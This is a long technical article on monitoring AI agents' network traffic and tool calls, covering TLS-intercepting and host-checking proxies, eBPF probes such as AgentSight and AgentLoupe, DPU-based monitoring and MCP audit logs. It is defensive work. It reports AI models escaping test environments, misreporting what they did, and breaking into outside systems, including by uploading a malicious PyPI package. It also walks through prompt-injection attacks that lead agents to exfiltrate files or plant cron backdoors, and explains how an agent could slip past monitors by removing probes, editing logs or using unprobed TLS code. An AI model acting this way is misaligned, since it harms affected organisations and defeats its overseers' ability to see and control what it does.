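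A more mundane problem is that many programs keep their own trust stores. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts which files and network hosts an agent can reach. OpenShell sets six environment variables so that Node.js, Deno, Python's requests library, curl, git and other programs accept its root certificate. If the company also inspects traffic at its network border, the sandbox needs the root certificate used for that inspection too, or downloads inside the sandbox will fail with certificate errors.

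### How much security interception cost in 2015 and 2016

The agent can check the certificate the proxy presents, but not the one the server presented to the proxy. Suppose an attacker reroutes the proxy's connection to a machine with a fake certificate for crm.example.com. A proxy that doesn't properly verify certificates accepts the fake one, then issues the agent a valid certificate for the same name. The agent sends its access token to the attacker over two encrypted connections, and no program reports an error.

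Durumeric and colleagues measured how common weak interception was by examining connections from the server's side. A browser identifies itself in the HTTP User-Agent header, and its ClientHello has a characteristic selection and order of ciphers and extensions. A proxy usually passes on the header but sends its own ClientHello. If the header names a browser and the ClientHello offers an extension that no version of that browser has supported, something has intercepted the connection.

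They examined 7.75 billion handshakes from three places. They found interception on 4.0% of connections to Mozilla's Firefox update servers, which only certain versions of the browser contact. The share was 6.2% on a group of shopping sites and 10.9% on US connections to Cloudflare, a content delivery network.

They then graded the security of each handshake. An A meant it was as good as a modern browser's, a B that it had weaker settings but no known attack applied, and a C that a known attack did apply. An F meant an active attacker on the path could intercept and decrypt the connection. Comparing the grade of the browser named in the header with the grade of the handshake that arrived gave these results:

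| Intercepted connections | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites, all | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, through network appliances | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of intercepted connections that became less secure (97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare) than its detailed results do. Even on the lower figures, interception weakened about 5% of all the US Cloudflare connections analysed, since 10.9% were intercepted and 45.3% of those became less secure.

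The row for network appliances most closely matches the case of a company that puts a proxy in front of its agents. The Firefox row is less relevant to companies because nearly half of its interceptions matched the default settings of one Android software library, mostly on mobile carriers' networks. Durumeric and colleagues could not tell which app was responsible. Their method can also miss a proxy that copies the browser's ClientHello, so they may have undercounted the more careful products.

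Laboratory tests had similar results. Browsers connected through twelve network appliances from well-known manufacturers to a site that presented expired, self-signed and otherwise faulty certificates. With default settings, eleven of the twelve appliances weakened the connection and five received an F. Three failed to validate certificates properly, including Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway, which did not validate them at all.

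### Whether a proxy can be as strict as a browser

Defenders of inspection can reply that these are faults of particular products. TLS allows a proxy to validate certificates as strictly as a browser does, and the same tests partly support this reply. Blue Coat's ProxySG earned the top grade by offering the server the same ciphers as the browser behind it. Many other products supported stronger settings than their defaults. On Cloudflare, 14% of intercepted connections were more secure than the browser alone would have made them, largely because the browsers were old and still offered RC4, a broken cipher.

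In practice few administrators had made the effort. Durumeric and colleagues looked at the 25 large networks with the highest interception rates and one dominant product, mostly financial firms, government agencies and universities. Interception made security worse in 24 of them, all except one bank. Some products also made good configuration hard. Cisco's let administrators choose the ciphers, but only by typing a rule into an undocumented text box.

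The top grade also didn't cover some checks that browsers of the time could make, using their makers' lists of revoked certificates and public logs of newly issued ones. None of the tested products supported such checks, so even the ProxySG was probably less strict overall than an up-to-date browser.

The reply is stronger for agents than for browsers. An agent usually connects through a general TLS library, which lacks many of the browser's additional checks, so interception removes less protection. TLS 1.3 also excludes RC4 and the other broken ciphers behind many of the bad grades, so a proxy that requires version 1.3 for its connection to the server can't negotiate them. But in every version of TLS, certificate validation still depends on the proxy's code, and if the proxy accepted an impostor's certificate, the impostor would receive the agent's token.

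Operators can use badssl.com, a site with deliberately faulty certificates, to test whether a proxy handles certificate errors properly. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends the site in its March 2017 alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*. Any certificate test there that stops a client connecting directly should also stop the same client behind the proxy. According to the alert, products often fail to pass certificate errors on to the client, so operators should run the test from the agent's machine, using the agent's software. The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after each proxy update.

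US agencies have warned about the risks of inspection without telling organisations to give it up. The 2017 alert advises them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before they start. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) points to further guidance from the National Security Agency on the risks of TLS inspection and ways to reduce them. *The NSA HSTS Security Feature Mystery*, by Netresec, a company that makes an interception tool, describes one paragraph of that guidance as impossible to understand.

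### Sandbox proxies that check only the host name

These proxies are now used with coding agents too. A developer who lets a coding agent run commands often puts it in a sandbox, and a proxy just outside the sandbox decides which connections may leave. Some of these sandbox proxies decrypt the traffic, while others check only its destination.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the built-in proxy in Claude Code's sandbox by default allows or refuses a connection based on the host name the program asks for, then relays the encrypted data without decrypting it. Docker's sandboxes for agents also restrict domains without inspecting content. With this approach, the agent checks the real server's certificate itself, no machine needs an extra root certificate, and the proxy holds no plaintext for a thief to steal.

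Both companies warn of two gaps in this design. If the operator allows a broad domain such as github.com, the agent can upload data to any account there. A program might also use domain fronting, in which it names an allowed site when it asks for the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. This is possible because many sites share the servers of one content delivery network. Anthropic advises operators who need stronger guarantees to add a proxy that decrypts traffic.

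NVIDIA's OpenShell decrypts traffic by default. Its proxy checks the first bytes of each connection and, if it recognises a TLS ClientHello, intercepts the connection with a CA that it created when the sandbox started. Each sandbox has its own CA, so a stolen key would endanger one sandbox rather than a whole company.

OpenShell refuses every connection unless a policy lists the host, the port and the program making the request. Even if the policy has no rules about content, the proxy checks that the host named in each HTTP request matches the destination it approved, which blocks domain fronting. An operator can add rules on the method and path of a request, for instance letting an agent read from an API but not write to it. At first the proxy only logs requests that break these rules. NVIDIA suggests watching the logs for a while before switching to a mode that blocks such requests.

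Proxy rules based on HTTP method and path don't help much with MCP. Every tool call to the customer database is a POST request to /mcp, whether it looks up a customer or deletes one. The proxy would have to read the Mcp-Name header or the JSON body to tell the two apart.

| | Proxy that checks host names | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | host name, port, size and timing | full requests and replies |
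| Who checks the server's certificate | the agent | the proxy |
| Extra root certificate on the agent's machine | not needed | needed |
| Domain fronting | can't detect it | can detect it |
| Rules for single requests to an allowed host | impossible | possible |
| Pinned keys and client certificates | work normally | usually need an exemption |
| Adding a credential to an encrypted request | impossible | possible |

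OpenShell's exemption is a setting called `tls: skip`, which makes the proxy relay a server's traffic without reading it. NVIDIA recommends it for servers that require a client certificate and for some protocols other than HTTP.

Either kind of proxy is a useful monitor only if the agent can't bypass it. Anthropic's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and the built-in web tools run outside it, so its proxy would miss all the sales agent's MCP traffic. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole agent program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

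OpenShell encloses the whole agent. With Docker, it turns off the container's network and leaves only a private channel to the proxy. Its virtual machines have no network device. In both cases, a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect anywhere. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, this barrier works only if the cluster enforces its network rules. Blocking connections this way is an advantage over exporting session keys, where a monitor has to detect connections with missing keys after they have opened.

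### Adding the credential at the proxy

A proxy that can change requests can also keep passwords and access tokens away from the agent. An agent might follow instructions hidden in a web page and reveal any token it holds. In the design Anthropic recommends, the agent sends its request without the token, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the token and forwards the request.

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder in place of the real key. The agent puts the placeholder where the key should go. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the operator has approved this credential for the host, port and path, swaps in the real key and encrypts the request for the server. With invented values, the change to one header looks like this:

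```
from the agent:   Authorization: Bearer placeholder-crm-01
to the server:    Authorization: Bearer 7f3c9ab2e1d04468
```

If the agent leaks the placeholder to an attacker's site, the attacker gets a string that no server accepts. The swap also helps keep working credentials out of decrypted captures, since a proxy that logs each request before the swap records the placeholder instead of the real credential.

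The agent can still misuse the credential through the proxy. Someone who has taken control of the sales agent could have it look up every customer in the database, and the proxy would supply the credential each time. Narrowing the credential's permissions and limiting what the proxy forwards can reduce this damage. The proxy also becomes a more attractive target, because it holds the real credentials of all the agents behind it.

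Operators can get some of these benefits without forging certificates. Claude Code's ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting replaces the address of the model's API with the proxy's. The agent then sends its requests to the proxy as unencrypted HTTP, and the proxy adds the API key and opens a TLS connection to the real API. This lets the operator read the model's replies and most of the tool calls in them, without installing a new root certificate or having to work around certificate pinning. If the connection between the agent and the proxy crosses a network, it needs its own protection, because anyone tapping it could read the prompts.

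For other services, Anthropic suggests a custom tool. The agent calls an MCP server outside the sandbox, and that server makes the authenticated request. Each service needs its own tool, whereas a decrypting proxy works with anything that uses HTTP. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar arrangement for git in Claude Code on the web, which sends all git traffic through a special proxy and keeps the credentials out of the sandbox.

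### What OpenShell's log contains

A proxy can keep a useful record without storing the content of any message. NVIDIA's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026) lists what a related product, NemoClaw, shows from OpenShell's decisions on outbound connections. For each one it gives the host, the port, the program that asked and the outcome. In the format that NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* documents, the customer lookup might produce these two lines (shortened, with invented values):

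```
NET:OPEN  [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/python3(212) -> crm.example.com:443 [policy:crm]
HTTP:POST [INFO] ALLOWED POST https://crm.example.com/mcp [policy:crm]
```

The first line requires no decryption. A proxy that only checks host names could also write it, if it could identify the program making the request. The line identifies the program on the machine that opened the connection, which Canale and Soulis's network sniffer could not do. It also names the policy that allowed the connection. For a refused connection, it would include the reason.

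The second line depends on decryption, but it still doesn't show which tool the agent called or which customer it asked about. An MCP gateway, which parses the tool calls, could record both.

The first line is enough for many purposes. It can show that an agent tried to contact an unfamiliar host at three in the morning, and it doesn't reveal any customer's name to someone who steals the log. An investigator who needs to know which records left the company would need much more information.

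OpenShell writes these logs in a file system separate from the agent's, so the agent can't easily edit them. But the program that writes them can drop events when it is overloaded, and it keeps only three daily files of each format. With Docker, the files are stored in temporary memory and disappear when the sandbox does. An organisation that needs the logs later has to copy them elsewhere while the sandbox is still running.

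### Reading a message and recognising a bad one

Decryption lets a monitor read a message, but the monitor still has to detect any problem with it. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) found in a small testbed that standard intrusion-detection rules raised almost no alerts on MCP traffic, even when it was readable.

Standard rules mostly match patterns that earlier malware has left in network traffic. When a diverted agent looks up the wrong customer, its traffic contains no such pattern. The request has the right format, goes to an approved server and carries a valid credential. It differs from a proper request only in the email address, and a monitor can't detect that error without information about the agent's task.

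An operator who knows the agent's job can write more useful rules. If the sales agent normally looks up about ten customers an hour, the monitor could raise an alert at fifty, or whenever the agent calls a tool that sales work never requires. To apply either rule, the monitor must see which tool each call uses. A log of host names doesn't show this because every call goes to the same server.

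## Reading messages on the machine where the agent runs

A program passes its messages to a TLS library in readable form to be encrypted, and the library decrypts the replies before returning them. A monitor on the same machine can copy both without session keys or forged certificates, and the connection stays encrypted all the way to the server. On Linux, a common tool for this is eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

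### Copying a message before TLS encrypts it

Engineers originally designed eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) to filter packets. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a verifier checks that the program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to. The program then runs when a chosen event occurs, such as a new process starting or a process opening a file.

The event can also be a call to a particular function in an ordinary program or library. The kernel places a breakpoint at the start of the function. When a process reaches it, the processor switches to the kernel, which runs the eBPF program and then lets the function continue. The application runs slightly slower but needs no changes.

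Programs that use OpenSSL typically send data with a function called SSL_write and receive it with SSL_read. For the customer lookup in the first section, the agent's call would look roughly like this:

```
SSL_write(connection, address of the data, 534)
```

At this point the 534 bytes at that address are still the readable HTTP request. The eBPF program copies them for a monitoring program, and OpenSSL then encrypts the original into the 556-byte record that a sniffer would capture. When the agent calls SSL_read, the decrypted reply isn't available yet, so the probe copies it when the function returns.

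Reading messages on the agent's machine does not help an eavesdropper on the network. The agent still checks the real server's certificate, pinned keys and client certificates work normally, and both endpoints can erase their session keys, which preserves forward secrecy. But the monitor's copies need careful protection because a stolen file of captured messages, unlike a stolen key log, is readable immediately.

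These probes copy messages but don't block them. Finneran (2026), in *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic*, describes using eBPF to intervene as well. Hooks on network sockets intercept agents' API calls to filter prompts, swap models or limit token use, without changes to the agents' code. A system that filters prompts has to read them and be able to hold them back, so it is closer to a proxy than to passive capture.

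### Matching messages to actions with AgentSight

A captured tool call shows which tool the model called and with what arguments. If the call runs a shell command, that command may start other programs, open files and contact servers, and the agent's own logs may not record any of this. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that records both the messages and the actions and tries to link them.

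AgentSight gets the prompts and replies from probes on SSL_write and SSL_read. A second eBPF program records when processes start, open files or connect to other machines. The kernel passes on only events from the agent's process and its descendants, because a busy machine produces far too many others.

Suppose the model tells a coding agent to compile a file. With invented values, the combined record might be:

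```
14:02:11.900  model's reply: run "gcc main.c"
14:02:11.960  process 212 (agent) starts process 340 (bash)
14:02:11.975  process 340 (bash) starts process 341 (gcc)
14:02:11.990  process 341 (gcc) opens main.c
```

AgentSight links the last line to the first in three ways. The process tree leads from gcc through bash back to the agent. The file was opened 90 milliseconds after the reply, within AgentSight's time window, which is 100 to 500 milliseconds long. The name main.c appears in both the reply and the request to open the file.

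Each of these can mislead. If an agent runs several tools at once, their events fall in the same window. A script can also build a file name as it runs, so the name never appears in the model's reply.

AgentSight then gives the linked record to a second language model, which looks for signs of an attack or a fault and returns an analysis with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The average was 2.9%, consistent with the abstract's figure of less than 3%, but the first two tasks exceeded that figure. Three runs are few for an agent that may take different steps each time. Zheng and colleagues also call this kind of capture more efficient than a proxy, but they did not test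 one.

In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made it read /etc/passwd, a list of the machine's user accounts, and send it to a collection server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. After the file had been sent, the second model classified the events as an attack with high confidence, because the actions did not fit the task.

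The other two cases involved faults. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents working together delayed one another by competing for locked files.

These cases show that AgentSight can produce a useful record, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would detect an attack. The study included only one attack, which AgentSight caught, but a monitor that catches one attack in five would have a 20% chance of doing the same. The study also doesn't measure false alarms. If a company's agents carry out 10,000 harmless tasks a day, a 1% false alarm rate would give its staff 100 cases a day to investigate.

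### Labels that outlast the agent

AgentSight loses track of an action that starts outside the agent's process tree or long after the model's reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to add an hourly job to cron, the Linux scheduler. The agent exits, and an hour later cron runs the job, which opens a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. AgentSight misses this because cron is not a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside its time window.

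AgentLoupe captures messages in much the same way but also labels whatever the agent touches. In the cron attack it works like this:

1. The agent sends a prompt, and AgentLoupe's code in the kernel gives the thread that sent it a number, say 41.
2. The agent writes a script and a schedule file. AgentLoupe stores the number 41 with the kernel's internal record of each file.
3. Cron opens the schedule file an hour later, and AgentLoupe gives the cron process the label 41.
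4. The shell that cron starts inherits the label, and so does the shell's connection to the attacker.
5. An investigator who searches for 41 finds both the original prompt and the connection.

The labels are in tables in the kernel's memory, so restarting the machine between steps 2 and 3 would break the link unless something saves and restores the labels.

Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a file that many programs read, all of them could be linked to one prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a cross-reference to the old one. But a label still shows only that a process touched something the agent had touched, so if a program opens a labelled file and later contacts a server, the connection is labelled even if it had nothing to do with the file.

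Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, it used 165 log entries to link the cron job's connection to the prompt that led to it. In the second, one agent session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to link the two sessions through the file. A language model then rated both attacks at threat level 5, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90. These are the model's own scores, so they don't measure how often it is right.

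Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. Their inference is convincing for the cron attack, because AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree. They also say they have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

They did compare the running times of the two tools on one machine, with five runs of each task:

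| Task for Claude Code | AgentSight, its developers' test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two studies used different machines, models and repositories, so the first two columns are only roughly comparable. AgentLoupe added no measurable overhead to compiling when its labels were switched off, so nearly all of the 7.7% comes from the labels. Most operators could probably accept either tool's overhead, especially since agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

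### Programs that the probes miss

A probe on SSL_write captures data only from programs that call that function. OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of it, both have a function with this name, but other TLS libraries, such as GnuTLS, do not. Programs written in Go normally use that language's own TLS code, and many written in Rust use a library called rustls. OpenSSL also has a variant called SSL_write_ex, which Python has used since version 3.10, so a monitor that probes only SSL_write would miss an agent written in current Python.

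The monitor also has to put the probe in the right file. Many programs share one copy of OpenSSL on the machine, but Node.js, for example, usually has its own copy built into its executable, so the probe has to go there. If the developer has removed the function names from the executable, someone has to find where SSL_write begins, perhaps again after each update.

AgentLoupe's probes cover OpenSSL and BoringSSL, and its system-call hooks work only on x86_64 processors, the type in most PCs and many servers. Bao and colleagues say that supporting another agent only requires attaching the probe to the correct function. That is reasonable when the operator chose the agent program, but an agent that can run commands can also download or write a program that uses different TLS code.

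AgentLoupe also recognises prompts and replies by markers in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so it may need new markers for other model services. It keeps only about 128 kilobytes of each piece of traffic it captures and flags any that it cuts short. A request containing a long conversation can be larger than this. If the agent program passed the whole request to SSL_write in one call, AgentLoupe would lose the end, which usually contains the newest tool results.

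These probes don't capture stdio messages between an agent and an MCP server, because those messages don't use TLS. But if the agent started the server, AgentSight records which files the server opens and which machines it contacts. These records give some indication of what the tool did.

### When the agent controls the machine

Zheng and colleagues call the points they monitor "tamper-proof boundaries", which is only partly true. An ordinary program can't open a file or a network connection without going through the kernel, so those events are hard to avoid. But SSL_write runs inside the agent's own process, and a program can encrypt its messages some other way.

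A monitor that records connections as well as messages can at least detect this. If a process connects to a server on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS, but the probes capture no messages from it, the process is probably using TLS code that has no probe. The monitor can then record which process contacted which server, but not what the process sent.

Installing these probes normally requires administrator rights. An agent running under an ordinary user account can't remove them, but one that has administrator rights, or gains them through a kernel flaw, can remove the probes, stop the monitoring program or change its records. The operator then has the same problem as Kennedy's bank, whose broker had access to the machine used to monitor him.

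Where the monitor can run therefore depends on how the operator isolates the agent. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a monitor outside them can cover the agents in all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so probes like these would normally have to run inside it, closer to the agent, even though a virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a container.

The monitor's access creates a security risk, because a probe on SSL_write copies every access token, password and customer record that the agent passes to that function. On a shared library, the probe runs for every program that uses the library, so without a filter it could also collect an employee's passwords from unrelated software. The method is therefore more suitable for a server that runs only agents than for someone's laptop. The placeholder credentials described in the previous section reduce the risk,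 because the probe can't copy a real token if the agent never has it.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both pass their records to a language model for analysis. If another company runs that model, the operator is sending the agent's messages to that company. The records may also contain hidden instructions that misled the agent, and these could mislead the analysing model too. Neither study tested this kind of attack.

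### Moving the monitor to separate hardware

If the agent's machine can't be trusted, the monitor can run on a different processor. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, September 2026) cites recent reports from AI labs that agents broke out of test environments and that some of these agents also misreported what they had done. NVIDIA's remedy is Sentry, monitoring software that runs on a networking device with its own processor, the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU).

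The agent runs on the server's main processor, and the DPU sits on the only path from the server to the model. NVIDIA's diagram of the OpenShell reference architecture (2026) also shows the agent's tools on the far side of the DPU. The OpenShell sandbox remains on the server. An agent that escaped the sandbox and took over the server's operating system would also have to break into the DPU to switch Sentry off.

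Sentry reads the content of messages as well as metadata. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes its gateway, DOCA Tower, as a transparent proxy that inspects the agent's traffic in both directions. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, DOCA Tower terminates TLS and checks requests against policy rules, and AI models classify the agent's communications. Sentry therefore handles messages as a decrypting proxy does, but from a better-protected place, and the agent's programs still have to trust its certificate.

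Another component, DOCA Argus, observes the server by reading parts of its memory directly, without installing anything on it. NVIDIA's *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI* lists running processes, their command-line arguments, hashes of program files, file access and network connections among the data Argus collects. These are similar to AgentSight's system events. NVIDIA says Argus extracts only operational and security data and exposes no personal information. That is hard to guarantee, because a command-line argument can contain a customer's email address or a password.

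An attacker who controls the kernel can change the server's memory, which NVIDIA calls "the authoritative source of truth" about the server's activity. Some malicious software, for example, hides a running process by removing it from the kernel's list of processes. Argus might detect this by comparing several parts of memory. Running Argus on a DPU protects its code and records from the attacker, but Argus still has to interpret data that the attacker may have falsified.

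The gateway doesn't have this weakness, since it reads the messages that actually leave the server. It can miss messages between programs on the same server and anything the agent encrypted before sending. NVIDIA says its DOCA software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other monitoring that installs nothing on the server, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses.

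Separate hardware is also harder to adopt than a probe, because an operator needs servers with the DPU and has to arrange the network so that agents have no other way out. The DPU's administrators should not be able to take instructions from the agent, and their passwords should differ from those on the server it runs on, because anyone who logs in to the DPU as an administrator may be able to read the agent's messages or turn the monitoring off.

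## Logs of tool calls kept by agent software and model providers

Either program on a TLS connection can also log what it sends and receives. An agent's operator can get such a log from the agent program, from a gateway that forwards the agent's MCP calls, or from the company that runs the model. The log omits anything that the program writing it doesn't record.

### One tool call as a log entry

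For the customer lookup in the first section, a gateway might write this entry (with invented values):

```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:02:11.418Z",
 "user": "j.okafor@example.com",
 "agent": "SalesAgent 1.0",
 "session": "s-5521",
 "trace_id": "7c1e09d2a4b85f63e0d94a1b27f6c358",
 "request_id": 7,
 "server": "crm.example.com",
 "tool": "find_customer",
 "arguments": {"email": "ana@example.org"},
 "result_type": "complete",
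 "is_error": false,
 "duration_ms": 84}
```

The user field links the call to a person. The gateway has to take the person's identity from a login or an access token, because the MCP message contains only the client software's name, which the agent program fills in itself. If ten salespeople share one token, the log doesn't show which of them made a call.

The session field groups the calls of one conversation. Earlier versions of MCP let a server issue a session ID, which the client then repeated in every request. The July version removed these IDs (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so the operator's own software now has to generate them.

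The trace ID can partly replace it. The July version fixes the names of the fields a client uses to pass on a trace ID for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs. An investigator can then follow the lookup from the agent to the MCP server and the database behind it, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes, but only if each program passes the ID on and logs its work under it.

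The request ID links a call to its result, because the server copies the ID into its reply. Two agents can use the same ID, so it identifies a call only together with the session or trace. One action can also have several request IDs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that needs more information during a call, such as the user's confirmation, returns the result type "input_required", and the client repeats the call under a new ID. The client must also use a new ID when it retries after a broken connection. The log then shows two calls. If the connection broke after the server had done the work, the tool may have run twice, which hardly matters for a customer lookup but does for a payment.

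### Whether MCP requires an audit log

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) correctly says that the MCP specification does not require audit logging of tool calls, but the specification does recommend it. Its page on tools says that clients "SHOULD" log tool usage for audit purposes. In technical standards, SHOULD means that developers may leave something out if they have a good reason, while MUST allows no exceptions. The page also lists things servers must do, such as checking inputs and controlling access, and logging is not on that list.

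The recommendation is one line long and doesn't say what to record, how to protect the records or how long to keep them. The same line was already in the November 2024 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The next version is not due until 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

MCP also has a separate feature called Logging, which lets a server send diagnostic messages to a client that asked for them. The July version advises developers against adopting it and suggests OpenTelemetry for structured records. MCP's Python software development kit already produces an OpenTelemetry record of every message, including how long it took and whether it failed. An operator still has to collect and store these records, and add the user's identity to use them as an audit log.

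### Gateways that forward every MCP call

An MCP gateway accepts an agent's calls and forwards them to the right servers. It reads as much as a decrypting proxy does, but the operator gives the agent the gateway's address, so the gateway can use a certificate for its own name. *Audit & Observability*, documentation from the gateway vendor MintMCP, recommends recording the user, session, tool name and connector for every call.

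A gateway can take the tool's name from the Mcp-Name header. An agent can't easily falsify this entry by putting a harmless name in the header and a different one in the body, because servers reject requests if the names differ. Server developers can also have particular arguments, such as the region where a database query should run, copied into headers. The specification warns against doing this with passwords or personal data. A gateway that logs only the headers would therefore record that the sales agent called find_customer at 14:02, but normally not which customer it asked about.

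A gateway can also check a series of calls for signs of an attack. Narayan and colleagues describe a banking agent that checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. Each call is permitted, but together they could be a theft. In their design, a proxy between the client and the servers assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the tools to sending something out. Checking the balance is stage 1 and listing the payees is stage 2. Adding a payee jumps two stages, to stage 4, which triggers a warning. The transfer is stage 6, and the proxy blocks it.

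A customer who pays a new supplier for the first time would make the same four calls, so the design's value depends heavily on its rate of false alarms, which nobody has measured. Narayan and colleagues published the design without a running system and tested it by tracing five attacks through the rules on paper. Their proxy also checks only the last ten calls, so an attacker could hide the steps among many harmless calls. The proxy also has to group calls by session, but MCP itself no longer indicates which calls belong to the same session.

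A gateway can log only the calls that the agent sends through it. If the agent starts an MCP server on its own machine and calls it over stdio, or contacts a service directly with curl, the gateway has no record of the call.

### Elastic's record of 13 million events

Hooks in the agent program can record local calls too. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how Elastic, a search and security software company, logged what its developers' coding agents were doing in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor can run an outside command at certain points in the agent's work. Elastic registered a script of about 280 lines for 13 kinds of event, including shell commands, MCP calls and the reading and editing of files. If the agent wants to run a project's tests, the following happens:

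1. Cursor pauses the agent, starts Elastic's script and passes it a description of the command in JSON.
2. The script immediately answers that Cursor may go ahead, and Cursor runs the command.
3. The script adds a line to a log file on the developer's machine.
4. Elastic's monitoring program, which was already on every machine, copies the line to a central database.
5. When the command has finished, Cursor runs the script again, and the script writes a second line.

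Each line has the user's name and email address, the machine, the session ID, the kind of event and, where they apply, the command, file path or MCP server. In the sample entry that Elastic published, the outcome and duration fields are empty because the script wrote the entry before the command ran. The result is in a later line. The main fields include no ID for the individual call, so an investigator has to match the two lines by session, command and time, or by details in Cursor's original message, which the script also keeps.

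In the two months after the May launch, Elastic recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. That is about 240 events per user per day, but fewer actions, because one command can produce several events.

The log gave Elastic's security staff information that other security software could not. An agent's commands run under the developer's account, so they look like the developer's own to software that monitors the machine, but only the agent's commands trigger the hooks. The staff can find which machines ran an agent that read a private key file last week, or look for a machine where such reads rise from four a day to twenty in an hour. They also learned that the company's developers were using more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. A gateway set up for the servers the company already knew about would have missed many of them.

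Elastic decided not to log file contents, prompts or the model's replies, which made the project easier to explain to its developers. But the script also stores Cursor's original message alongside the main fields, so it records any new field as soon as Cursor adds it. Elastic considers this an advantage, but it could also capture content that nobody meant to collect. A company that copies the design would be safer storing only fields from an approved list.

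Elastic acknowledges several gaps. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. The log file belongs to the developer's account, so the developer can change it before the monitoring program copies it. The agent runs under the same account, so an agent diverted by a hidden instruction could also edit the file. On the Linux machines, Cursor's own console delivers the hooks, but only to people who are logged in to the company's Cursor account.

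Some of the gaps were accidental. Cursor could not run a script whose path contained a space, and it gave no error. It also read the hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that sent nothing until someone restarted Cursor.

The script answers Cursor before it writes to the log, so that a full disk or a bug can't hold up a developer. If the write then fails, the log is missing a line. Cursor has a setting that blocks an action when the hook fails, but it wouldn't help if the script had already given permission. A company that needs a complete record would have to write the line before answering, and accept that its agents will stop working whenever logging fails.

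Even a hook that never fails records only what the agent asked for. If the agent runs a script called build.py, the log contains that command but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. Kernel-level tools such as AgentSight can record some of that activity.

### The model provider's logs

The model provider's API logs can contain the prompts, the tool calls and the results that the agent program sent back. An agent that has taken over the machine it runs on can't edit these logs. But an API key usually identifies an account or a project, so the operator needs its own records to link a request to a person. The provider also decides how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

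When an agent runs in a provider's cloud, these logs may be almost the only record the operator has of its tool calls. The agent calls its tools from the provider's network, so the operator's network carries only the employee's connection to the service. If the agent uses one of the operator's own MCP servers, that server can log the call. For all other calls, the operator depends on whatever records the provider makes available.

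Some of what the model writes never reaches the operator in readable form. In May 2025 OpenAI added an option to its Responses API to return a model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer, as encrypted data. The agent program sends the data back with its next request, and OpenAI decrypts it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models that month, its API began returning a summary of their reasoning, with the full text encrypted in a field called the signature.

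This encryption is separate from TLS. A decrypting proxy, a kernel probe or a hook would copy the encrypted block with the rest of the response but could not decrypt it, because only the provider has the key.

### Four break-ins found in stored transcripts

Anthropic can read its models' reasoning, and a series of incidents in 2026 showed how useful this is. During tests of their hacking skills, four Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

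Anthropic found the break-ins in stored transcripts, but it searched them only after OpenAI reported on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began reviewing transcripts two days later and had found three incidents by the following day. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third.

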